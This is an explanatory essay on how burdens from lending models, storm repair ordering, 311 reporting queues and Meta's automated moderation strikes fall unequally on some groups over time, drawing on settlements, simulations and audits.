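In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending. The state attorney general's office alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen consumers (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

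Earnest had used such models since 2014 in a three-stage process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). "Knockout rules" rejected some applicants early, so nothing later could make up for whatever had triggered the rule. The models also helped set loan terms and prices, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), so an applicant could pass every stage and still pay more. But the process was not fully automated. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, says the allegations also covered manual underwriting.

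The company signed an assurance of discontinuance, which takes the place of a court order, so the settlement does not mean a court found that the models discriminated. The allegations concern unequal effects and the failure to guard against them. They do not establish that a gap grew over time.

Earnest must now maintain a detailed governance structure for its models and report regularly on its compliance, according to DLA Piper and to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). If the reports included each group's refusals and prices every year, they could reveal a growing gap. If they also linked repeat applications, they could show whether the company keeps refusing the same people.

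Massachusetts acted while federal enforcement was shrinking. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how financial firms look for discrimination in their models, describes the current administration's efforts to dismantle the fair-lending rules that shaped those practices. Regulation B, a central federal rule on credit discrimination, also changed in 2026.

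## What happens in power restoration and city repairs?

After a storm, a utility with too few crews has to decide which lines to repair first, and a city with too few inspectors has to decide which fallen trees to inspect first. People make most of these decisions using simple ranking rules. Software collects and counts the reports but, unlike a lender's scoring model, seldom determines the outcome. Researchers have designed algorithms that would set the order automatically, but the ones described here have run only in simulations or on records of past storms.

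### The usual order of repair

Utilities generally repair the high-voltage backbone of the network first. They give priority to hospitals, water treatment and emergency services, and then make the repairs that will restore the most load (electricity demand) in the least time (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, *Restoring Power Fairly*, 2026).

Suppose a crew has to repair two lines, one serving 1,000 homes and the other 100, and each repair takes five hours. If the crew starts with the larger line, the homes go without power for a combined 6,000 hours. If it starts with the smaller one, the total is 10,500. Any supervisor would approve the first choice, and so would a resident who didn't know which line served her home. But the 100 homes wait ten hours while the others wait five. The number of homes on a line hardly changes between storms, so the same homes come last each time. After six such storms,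 the homes on the smaller line have each spent 60 hours without power, compared with 30 for those on the larger line.

Under this rule, people in small or isolated areas wait longest. In *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023) point out that vulnerable communities also tend to be further from commercial and industrial centres, and that public investment in their infrastructure has long been lower. They call the standard routines "procedurally fair" but warn that these could worsen existing inequality.

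### Repair requests in Tallahassee

A utility has to know who lacks power to send crews where most customers lack it. Officials in Tallahassee, Florida, told researchers they struggle to get this information after a hurricane, so they often rank areas by the number of repair requests from residents. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, analysed the city's records from Hurricane Michael in October 2018. Areas with ten or fewer requests had outages 34.19 percent longer than areas with more. Poorer areas also waited longer, with a correlation of −0.61 between average income and outage length.

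Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that residents of disadvantaged areas are less aware of how to submit a request. If 500 homes lose power in each of two areas, and one household in ten reports the outage in the first area but only one in fifty does in the second, officials receive 50 requests from the first and 10 from the second. They send the crew to the first area and can justify the choice by the number of requests.

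The records are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Few requests may come from an area because few of its homes have lost power, in which case a rule based on the true number of customers without power would also put it last. The two comparisons don't adjust for storm damage or population, and they cover only one hurricane.

Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the ranking with a method called EPOPR, which first predicts how long each repair will take and then chooses the order. For the area that comes $m$-th in the order,

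$$T_{\text{outage}}^{(m)}=\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}T_{\text{repair}}^{(j)}+T_{\text{travel}}+T_{\text{repair}}^{(m)}$$

so each area waits for all the repairs ahead of it. EPOPR predicts each repair time as a range. Areas with few past requests supply little data, which would normally make their ranges less reliable, so the method calibrates the ranges separately for low-, middle- and high-income areas. The aim is for the range to contain the true repair time 90 percent of the time in every group. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error in a simulator, then picks the next area to repair. It tries to minimise the average outage while keeping the difference between income groups below a limit. The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of hours by which one group's outages would have to change to match another's.

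In a simulation with 55 areas, EPOPR reduced the average outage from 57.5 hours under the city's actual restoration order to 45.8 hours, a drop of 20.44 percent. It reduced the largest difference between income groups by 49.87 percent, from 17.3 to 8.7, still slightly above the researchers' limit of 8. Compared with the best existing method they tested, EPOPR reduced the average outage by 3.60 percent and the difference by 14.19 percent.

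Most of the gain in equality was possible without the fairness limit. A route planner that only minimised travel and repair time cut the average outage to 49.3 hours and the difference to 11.4 hours, more than two thirds of EPOPR's reduction in the difference. The city's actual order was slow as well as unequal, so officials could have made repairs both faster and more equal. But the simulated repair team started with a list of every area that needed repairs, which Tallahassee's officials lacked.

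### What a fairer order costs

Once a utility is already using its crews efficiently, equality has a price. Mao and colleagues estimated it on a standard test network with 33 connection points. In their invented disaster, six lines are down, ten workers are available, and the planner has 24 hours. The cheapest plan leaves one area dark for 17 hours, because the area has low demand and no generators of its own. The researchers then had the planner maximise the service of whichever location is served worst. If $\gamma_{i,t}$ is the fraction of location $i$'s demand that the utility meets in hour $t$, this *max-min* plan solves

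$$\max\;\min_i\;\frac{1}{24}\sum_{t=1}^{24}\gamma_{i,t}$$

The plan schedules the dark area's line to be repaired third instead of later. The first three repairs take 95 worker-hours, so the area gets power after ten hours.

| Plan | Service lost at the worst-served location | Change in total demand served | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 17 hours | – | – |
| Fairer, with a cost limit | 14 hours | −1.0% | +8.6% |
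| Max-min | 10 hours | −5.8% | +52.4% |

The first three hours of improvement cost much less than the next four. Costs rise faster than service falls because Mao and colleagues assign a cost of $2,000 to each megawatt-hour that customers go without, while supplying one costs $73. Their figures imply that unmet demand nearly doubles under the max-min plan, from about 6.5 to 12 percent of total demand. Much of the increase falls on a larger area that has its own generator and batteries but runs short of power between 5 and 11 p.m. Other fair plans without a cost limit raised costs by up to 88 percent.

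The team also tried giving priority to vulnerable locations, which resembles giving more weight to some people's hours when calculating cumulative burden. This sometimes required no change to the repairs. On one reconnected stretch of the network, a location with the highest vulnerability score kept full power while two with the lowest score took larger cuts. The scores were random numbers from 1 to 5, and the percentages describe one imaginary storm, so they are poor estimates of what a real city would give up.

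Hours without power are also an incomplete measure of hardship. *Multi-agent Modeling of Hazard-Household-Infrastructure Nexus for Equitable Resilience Assessment* (Esmalian, Wang and Mostafavi, 2021) simulated hurricanes in Harris County, Texas, and counted a household as suffering hardship once an outage lasted longer than that household could tolerate. Tolerance was estimated from surveys from three real hurricanes. In the simulations, restoring power to vulnerable areas first effectively made hardship more equal, especially in severe storms.

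### Blackouts in Texas and Louisiana

When electricity demand exceeds supply, grid operators choose whom to cut off, as they did in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Rolling blackouts are supposed to move from one neighbourhood to the next so that everyone shares the loss. In *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022) compared these managed outages with the damage from Hurricane Ida in Louisiana six months later, where no one chose which areas were hit. They could not obtain outage records for Texas, so they inferred outages from drops in mobile phone activity.

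Across all of Harris County, which includes Houston, outage lengths did not differ significantly by income or ethnicity. The researchers then looked only at the worst-hit areas, where outages had reached at least 70 percent. The poorest quarter of these areas had outages about three days longer on average than the rest, a statistically significant difference. Areas where more than 80 percent of residents were Hispanic had a similar gap, but it was not significant. The income result is weaker evidence because the researchers singled out the worst-hit areas after finding no significant difference overall.

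In Louisiana, the typical outage on the coast lasted a day longer in richer areas, while inland it lasted a day longer in poorer areas. Outages were also longer in areas with more Black residents, by one day on the coast and two inland. None of these differences was statistically significant. Inland outages were significantly longer in areas with larger populations, by 3.5 days on average, which is the opposite of what a rule favouring the most customers would produce if the damage were equal everywhere.

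Coleman and colleagues also found that managed outages were 3.5 to 20 percent more unequal from place to place on one index, but on another index the inland hurricane outages were more unequal than the Texas blackouts. The two storms therefore provide some evidence for the worry about poor neighbourhoods in severe blackouts, but little evidence that poorer areas always wait longer.

### Estimating the reports that nobody makes

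Cities also use residents' requests to guide everyday repairs. New York residents report problems such as fallen branches to the city's 311 service, which receives more than three million reports a year by phone, text or app. For street trees, parks department staff decide which reports to inspect first. They favour dangerous types of problem, those with several reports, and those reported earlier. An inspector then rates the risk, and the department schedules a crew.

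If a neighbourhood sends few reports, it may have few problems or it may have residents who seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell these apart by using repeated reports of the same incident. (This is a different Liu from the one who modelled lending.) The first report establishes that the incident exists. The pace of later reports then shows how quickly people report incidents of that kind. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate $\lambda$, the estimate is

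$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i-s_i)} \qquad\qquad \text{average delay before the first report}=\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

where $s_i$ is the time of the first report on incident $i$, $e_i$ is the time of the inspection or a fixed cut-off, whichever is earlier, and $M_i$ is the number of further reports in between.

Suppose three fallen branches wait 10, 5 and 15 days for inspection after they are first reported, and receive 2, 0 and 1 further reports in that time. That is three further reports in 30 days, or one every ten days, so a branch of this kind probably lies there for about ten days before anyone reports it. Counting the first reports as well would give six in 30 days and a delay of only five days. That would be wrong because the city only learns of branches that someone reports, so every branch on record has at least one report.

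Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied a fuller version, which adjusts for the tree's size and condition and the risk it poses, to reports from 2017 to 2020. The estimated average delays before a first report were:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal tree damage | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

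The delay in Queens is about twice as long in every row because this version of the model applies the same borough effect to all types of problem. A finer comparison by census tract found that residents of some tracts reported problems three times as fast as residents of others. Reporting was faster in tracts with higher incomes, more white residents or more residents with degrees. It was also faster in dense tracts, where more people walk past a fallen branch, but adjusting for density barely changed the demographic differences. Some of the demographic patterns differed in Chicago, where the researchers studied reports on streets and water.

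### How a queue turns silence into neglect

Suppose equally dangerous branches fall in Manhattan and Queens on the same day. The Queens branch enters the queue about two days later, behind reports made elsewhere in the meantime. It also gathers further reports half as fast, so after ten days in the queue it would typically have about two, compared with four or five for the Manhattan branch. Since the department gives priority to early and repeated reports, slow reporting puts Queens at a disadvantage in both ways. A manager who checked only how quickly staff responded to each report would miss the delay before the first report.

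Liu, Bhandaram and Garg estimate that the most dangerous problems typically took two days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. Late reporting explains only part of this gap, because inspections and repairs also took longer in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them, so encouraging people to report more would do little to shorten the delay there.

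The parks department is considering several changes in response to the research. It could rank incidents by the estimated date they occurred instead of the date they were reported, send more staff to places where reports come late, or inspect those places without waiting for a report. If total capacity stayed the same, some residents would wait longer. If every borough had the typical citywide delay for the most dangerous problems, Queens would get repairs about 2.5 times as fast, and Manhattan would wait about twice as long.

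Counting repeated reports works for a branch in the street, which strangers notice separately, but works badly for a cold apartment building, where neighbours may agree that one of them will call. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg, 2017) instead used features such as age and ownership to predict which New York apartment buildings would have heating or hot water violations. In the winter of 2016–17, 13.8 percent of the buildings had a predicted violation but no complaint. The areas around these buildings had more unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English than areas with more complaints than predicted. However, the predictions were only about 75 percent accurate, and the city had issued violations to just 5.14 percent of buildings over the preceding winters. Many of the 13.8 percent may therefore have been warm.

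Disadvantaged areas sometimes send more requests. *Electricity inaccessibility across historically redlined and present-day disadvantaged areas*, a study of New York from 2017 to 2019, found that the most disadvantaged census tracts made nearly six times as many 311 calls about power outages per household as the most privileged ones. They also had more interruptions. A queue based on those calls might well favour poorer areas, so Tallahassee's pattern may not hold in other cities.

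### Inspecting floods that nobody has reported

Floods offer another clue to missing reports, because a flooded street usually has flooded neighbours. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used this to estimate which parts of New York had flooded without anyone telling the city. Their model estimates each tract's chance of flooding from its surroundings, along with its reporting rate $\psi$, the probability that someone reports a flood if there is one. In simplified form, if the surroundings suggest a probability $q$ of flooding, then

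$$P(\text{flood}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{q\,(1-\psi)}{1-q\,\psi}$$

Suppose $q$ is 40 percent. If no one reports a flood, the probability falls to about 6 percent in a tract where residents report 90 percent of floods, but only to 37.5 percent where they report 10 percent, so an inspector should still check the second tract. Agostini and colleagues' estimated reporting rates cover about this range. Pooling three storms from 2021 to 2023, they found that the average rate was 24 percent higher for white residents than for Black residents and 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents.

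They tested the model on Hurricane Ida, which also flooded New York, using reports from roughly the first four hours to predict where later reports would come from. Given one tract with a later flood report and one without, the model ranked the first higher 68 percent of the time, compared with 63 and 65 percent for two simpler methods. A version that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere did just as well on this test. But when the researchers used each version to choose 100 tracts without reports for inspection, the version with varying rates came much closer to serving non-white residents and people without a high school degree in proportion to their numbers.

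That result shows who would receive inspections, but it doesn't show that the inspectors would find more floods. Nobody has a complete record of which streets flooded, so the test relied on later reports, which have the same gaps as the early ones. A city could find out by sending some inspectors to randomly chosen tracts with no reports after the next storm.

### The same places, storm after storm

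The evidence from Tallahassee, Texas and Louisiana covers only one event in each place, so it can't show drift. Studies of several storms are rarer. Ganz and colleagues studied eight hurricanes between 2017 and 2020 that caused outages in 588 southeastern counties, many of which appear in the data more than once. After adjusting for wind, flood risk and the number of customers who lost power, they found that outages lasted 6.1 percent longer, or about 170 minutes on average, for every 10 percentile points a county ranked higher nationally in socioeconomic vulnerability. Vulnerability related to race, housing or household composition had no significant effect.

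The longest record comes from satellites. In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) measured how much night-time light census tracts in 18 states lost during 30 hurricanes from 2012 to 2024. The data cover about 39,500 tracts, averaging roughly four storms each. Tracts that ranked higher for minority population and limited English lost more light in 29 of the 30 storms. After adjustment for tree cover and paved surfaces, this difference in severity disappeared, but higher-ranked tracts were still more likely to lose power at all. Each ten-percentile-point rise in the ranking was associated with a 3.47 percentage point higher chance of an outage before that adjustment and a 0.70 point higher chance after it.

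These gaps exist before repair crews set out, so a fairer repair order could close only part of them. The evidence of slower recovery was weaker. It was clearest for tracts with many mobile homes, crowded housing or few cars, and uncertain for tracts with large minority populations. Satellites measure light from streets and shops as well as homes, and they can't detect whether a household has a generator.

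Lim and colleagues found only weak signs that the gap per storm had changed over time, but even a steady gap adds up. If two tracts were 50 percentile points apart on the minority ranking, the higher-ranked one would have, on average, about 0.7 more outages over four storms using the larger estimate, or 0.14 more using the smaller. The researchers compared tracts storm by storm, but someone could use their data to add up each tract's outages and check this calculation.

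Ordinary outages follow a similar pattern. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* uses records from 2,038 American counties. The most vulnerable quarter of counties had a median of three outages a year lasting eight hours or more, compared with one in the least vulnerable quarter, though counties within each group varied widely. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) describes a feedback loop between vulnerability and slow recovery. Testing for this loop would require measuring a community's vulnerability before and after each outage. Lim and colleagues used vulnerability scores from 2020 for all 30 storms, so their data can't show whether outages made anyone more vulnerable.

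Wildfire prevention is one area where researchers have designed decisions to account for repeated outages. On dangerous days, power companies switch off lines that might start a fire, and the same communities may lose power several times in a season. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) observe in *Sharing the Load* that many combinations of lines would reduce the fire risk by about the same amount while cutting off different people. Their scheduling method balances fire risk, total power lost and fairness, so that a few communities don't bear most of the shutoffs. If two choices are almost equally safe, an operator who knows which town lost power last week can choose the one that spares it.

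## What happens in content moderation?

Social media companies routinely add up the burdens each person has received, which clinics and power companies seldom do. When Meta removes a post from Facebook or Instagram for breaking its rules, it may add a *strike* to the author's account, and the number of strikes helps determine her next penalty. When a mistaken removal adds a strike, she loses the post and moves closer to losing her account.

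### From a flag to a disabled account

Software makes the first decision about many posts. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, describe how this worked for Facebook comments in the United States. A *classifier*, a program that sorts content into types, scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author. If the author had recently broken the rules, Facebook also blocked them from posting for a day. User reports and other systems could also trigger or prevent these steps.

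A removal doesn't always lead to a strike. Under the rules on Meta's *Counting strikes* page, the company ignores most violations in posts more than 90 days old, and it may count several posts removed together as one strike. Every strike expires after a year. The usual penalties on Facebook, from Meta's *Restricting accounts*, are:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
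| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

Breaking a more severe rule, such as the one on dangerous individuals and organisations, can bring extra restrictions from the first strike.

Meta disables an account once its strikes reach a set threshold, and it has a separate threshold for severe strikes, according to a June 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation. The decision does not include either number. Meta can also disable an account after a single very serious violation, such as a credible death threat.

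Users would struggle to work out which penalties they face. The Board pointed out that Meta's *Disabling accounts* page mentions 30-day restrictions after five strikes, while under the penalties described above they come after ten. Instagram also counts strikes but never suspends accounts temporarily. Its main intermediate penalty is a ban on live broadcasting, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can use anyway.

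Software will probably make more of these decisions. Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years to find severe violations, such as scams, with fewer mistaken removals. The company will also rely less on outside firms to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its own experts will still write the policies and train and evaluate the software.

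### Error rates and error counts

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta estimated that it removed less than one piece in 1,000 by mistake. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts the number of mistakes at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The error rate is much higher as a share of removals than as a share of all content. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says that above 90 percent of removals on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram were correct, so up to one in ten removals on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram could have been mistakes.

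None of these figures shows how many mistakes one person receives. Suppose she makes $n$ harmless posts a year, the platform wrongly removes a share $e$ of them, a share $s$ of those removals carries a strike, and she gets a share $a$ of the strikes reversed. The number of wrongful strikes left on her account is

$$F = n\,e\,s\,(1-a)$$

In a hypothetical example, the members of two activist groups each post ten harmless comments a day. The software wrongly removes 0.1 percent of group A's comments and 0.2 percent of group B's. Every removal carries a strike, and nobody appeals. A reviewer who sampled harmless comments would find the software right 99.9 percent of the time for group A and 99.8 percent for group B. Yet the average member gets 3.7 wrongful strikes a year in group A and 7.3 in group B. If the mistakes fall at random, the threshold rule widens the gap further, because about 8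 percent of group A and 59 percent of group B reach seven strikes within the year.

Someone who posted once a day would almost never collect that many strikes through errors alone, so wrongful strikes are mostly a risk for people who post a lot, such as journalists and campaigners. In practice, mistakes probably also cluster on people who keep writing about one subject in one dialect.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

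In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into wider violence, with Hamas firing rockets at Israel and Israel bombing Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta, alleging that it was restricting Palestinian speech and complaining about antisemitic posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, conducted the review using interviews, internal data and individual cases, and published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

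BSR found greater *over-enforcement* (mistaken removals and penalties) of Arabic content than of Hebrew content, even after adjusting for the number of speakers. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating content at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR thought this was largely because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and because its rules on dangerous organisations incorporated American legal duties concerning terrorist groups. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break those rules when they discussed politics, and the penalties were especially severe.

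The consultants found no evidence that Meta or its staff intended to harm either group. They did find unintentional bias, in which policies that seem neutral affect people differently. They suggested that Meta's classifiers might make more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects, and that some posts might have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, so they could repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

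Some errors came from people under pressure. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew. A contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa by copying terms from an American government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Many people were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and their posts disappeared from the hashtag's search results.

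The mistaken removals had lasting effects because they left what BSR calls "false" strikes, which reduced the reach of people's later posts. Meta cancelled a strike when the user won an appeal, but people who had not appealed kept theirs. Under the one-year rule, a false strike from a crisis lasting a few weeks could count against someone for most of the following year.

Appeals can create a gap even when the software makes the same number of mistakes for each group. If two groups of activists each receive 3.7 wrongful strikes, and one gets half of them reversed while the other gets a tenth, the first is left with about 1.8 and the second with 3.3. New York's repair queue has a similar weakness, since the city learns only of the problems that residents report. Meta's users also couldn't contest every penalty, because the company told them when it made their accounts harder to find in searches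 but not when it ranked their posts lower in other people's feeds.

BSR could not say how much content Meta should have removed in either language, because no data existed on how much content in Israel and Palestine broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted more content that broke the rules or came close to doing so, systems that were equally accurate in both languages could still make more mistakes per Arabic speaker. The internal data also did not meet the standard for formal publication, and BSR states that its review is not an audit. The review covers one crisis and cannot show whether the gap between the languages grew.

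The review also found greater *under-enforcement* in Hebrew, meaning that Meta more often left violating posts up. This finding rests on documents and interviews, because Meta had no measure of under-enforcement. The company lacked a Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Meta made both kinds of error in both languages. It wrongly removed some Israeli users' posts, and it left up some posts that incited violence against Israelis.

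A count of removals can show the burden on people whose posts are mistakenly taken down, but it leaves out the burden on people targeted by threats that moderation misses. A new Hebrew classifier might protect more people from incitement. If it also wrongly removed more Hebrew posts, it would narrow the gap in mistaken removals between Arabic and Hebrew without restoring any Arabic posts.

### Surveys and audits

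Some of the earlier evidence of unequal errors comes from a 2021 survey of users of several platforms by Haimson and colleagues. According to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), Black and trans respondents reported losing posts about their own experiences even though the posts followed the rules. Conservative respondents also reported many removals, so a simple count would have made the groups look alike, but their removed posts typically did break rules on hate speech or misinformation.

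Ungless and colleagues surveyed 627 people in the United Kingdom who had posted on TikTok. Marginalised users often felt that the platform had removed or suppressed content that broke no rules. The survey measured what users believed, and a user can't easily tell whether TikTok suppressed a video or few people wanted to watch it.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is an audit that directly tested five commercial moderation tools. In 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to tools from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. They used four collections of texts that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless.

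The tools made very different trade-offs. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly indirect hate speech, Perspective flagged only 1.2 percent of harmless texts but missed 75.4 percent of hateful ones. Google's tool missed 35.5 percent of hateful texts but flagged 39.1 percent of harmless ones. Google's errors also fell unevenly across groups. Given 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

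In another test, Hartmann and colleagues changed one word in each sentence from a term for a majority group to one for a minority. The word "gay" raised the average hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people usually lowered it slightly, so the bias did not affect every minority. The tools also tended to flag slurs that a group had reclaimed and replies that criticised hate speech, while missing hateful texts that named no group.

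The audit tested texts about groups rather than texts by their members, so it would show a gap between users only if gay people, for example, wrote the word "gay" more often than others did. That is plausible, but the audit didn't measure it. The collections also contained about equal amounts of hateful and harmless text, unlike an ordinary feed. Platforms choose their own score thresholds and may have people check the results. The companies may also have updated their tools since 2024.

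Unequal protection can arise even before anyone trains a classifier, because people disagree about what to remove. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women wanted to remove a typical comment 33 percent of the time and men 30 percent. The figure for Asian respondents was 39 percent.

The researchers then simulated teams of 20 moderators with different demographic makeups. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. The researchers measured how much each team reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. A team that matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, reduced it by 15.0 percent for men and 12.1 percent for women. A team that matched the American population reduced it by 14.9 percent for men and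 17.5 percent for women. Black users got the smallest reduction of the four racial groups with every realistic team, including the representative one, between 10.6 and 13.5 percent.

Chen and Lee's simulation identifies a burden that an audit of mistaken removals would miss. It also suggests that a company could train a classifier to copy its labellers perfectly and still protect some users less than others. Chen and Lee do not estimate any platform's errors, and a smaller reduction in perceived toxicity doesn't mean that moderators broke a rule.

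### When deletion improves behaviour

Users would collect strikes more slowly if having a comment deleted led them to follow the rules. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, tested this with 412 million comments that American adults posted in English on Facebook between June and August 2022. They compared comments that scored just below the deletion threshold with those just above it. The two sets were nearly alike, but Facebook was much more likely to delete those above the threshold. The researchers did not run a randomised experiment because leaving some users unmoderated could have exposed others to harm.

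Because Facebook did not delete every comment above the threshold, the researchers divided the change in later behaviour by the change in the chance of deletion:

$$\text{effect of a deletion}=\frac{\overline{Y}_{\text{just above}}-\overline{Y}_{\text{just below}}}{P(\text{deleted})_{\text{just above}}-P(\text{deleted})_{\text{just below}}}$$

Here $\overline{Y}$ is the average number of a user's later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Suppose it is 0.07 lower just above the threshold, where the chance of deletion is 60 percentage points higher. One deletion then reduces that number by 0.07 divided by 0.6, or about 0.12.

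The actual result was close to that for people with no recent violations. In the week after a deletion, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments on average. Similar users just below the threshold had 0.23 comments hidden or deleted, so the drop was about half, and it lasted at least four weeks. These users also posted about a third fewer comments in the first week, but that effect was no longer statistically significant after three weeks. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Hiding a comment had no significant effect.

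This is good evidence that automated enforcement can reduce later violations, which would make people accumulate strikes more slowly. But the researchers counted a violation whenever Facebook's systems hid or deleted a comment. Someone who lost a harmless comment and learned to avoid the words that triggered the classifier would appear to break the rules less often. The results are averages for people near the threshold, with no separate figures for groups whose comments the software misclassifies more often. They also cover only one rule, applied to English comments in the United States.

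### Meta's repairs

Meta changed its penalties in 2023, after repeated criticism from the Oversight Board. Under the old system, people could quickly receive a 30-day block on posting, sometimes because of a mistake. Monika Bickert, then Meta's vice president of content policy, announced that restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation, though serious violations would still have immediate consequences. Bickert wrote in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes do not break the rules again within 60 days. This figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have stopped without a warning.

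The reform left the removals unchanged but reduced the consequences of each mistake. It would not necessarily make the penalties more equal. If posting bans began at three strikes, about 71 percent of activists in group A and 98 percent in group B would be banned. With a threshold of seven, the ratio of group B's ban rate to group A's would rise from 1.4 to nearly 8, much as the ratio rose with more lenient thresholds at the payments company.

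Meta also lets people clear a first strike by completing a short lesson on the rule they broke. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that between 12 January and 10 April 2025, more than 7.1 million eligible Facebook users opened the notice about their violation, 2.6 million started the lesson and 2.1 million finished it. The company's summary in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) emphasises that 80 percent of those who started the lesson finished it. Of everyone who opened the notice, about 30 percent finished the lesson.

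Most people who started the lesson also answered a survey, and over 35 percent of those on Facebook, more than 700,000 people in three months, chose "You misunderstood my post". Some of them were surely wrong, but the lesson lets those who were right clear the strike without having to prove it. Unlike the lesson, a successful appeal also restores the post.

People can use the lesson only once in 12 months, and only for a first, non-severe violation. It excludes posts that glorify dangerous organisations, so it would offer little help to people with false strikes like many of those in May 2021. If one group uses the lesson less than another, perhaps because fewer of its members open the notice, the lesson could widen the gap in strikes between the groups while reducing the total.

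In January 2025, Meta began to focus its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, and to rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by that quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that it had cut them by more than 75 percent by the next. In the first quarter, the amount of violating content on Meta's platforms stayed largely the same for most types of problem.

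A national or global total may improve without every group benefiting. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the number of mistaken removals grows when Meta removes more content, even if the share of correct removals stays the same. A crisis in one region can cause such an increase. Meta estimates the share of correct removals by having people relabel a sample, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. If all the reviewers misread a dialect the same way the classifier does, they would record its mistakes as correct removals.

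### The Oversight Board's decision on a permanent ban

In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on whether Meta was right to disable an account permanently. Meta referred the case, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, according to the Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. The owner had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta disabled the account in 2025, and the Board agreed with that decision.

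The account had nearly reached the automatic threshold for removal. Meta had restricted it ten times, seven of them for 30 days, yet each restriction only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. The Board doubted that this would change the behaviour of someone whose violations were ordinary posts. It suggested a temporary ban on posting as an intermediate penalty. The strike system had also failed the journalist, who got the threats removed only by complaining to Meta employees she knew. The Board wrote that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

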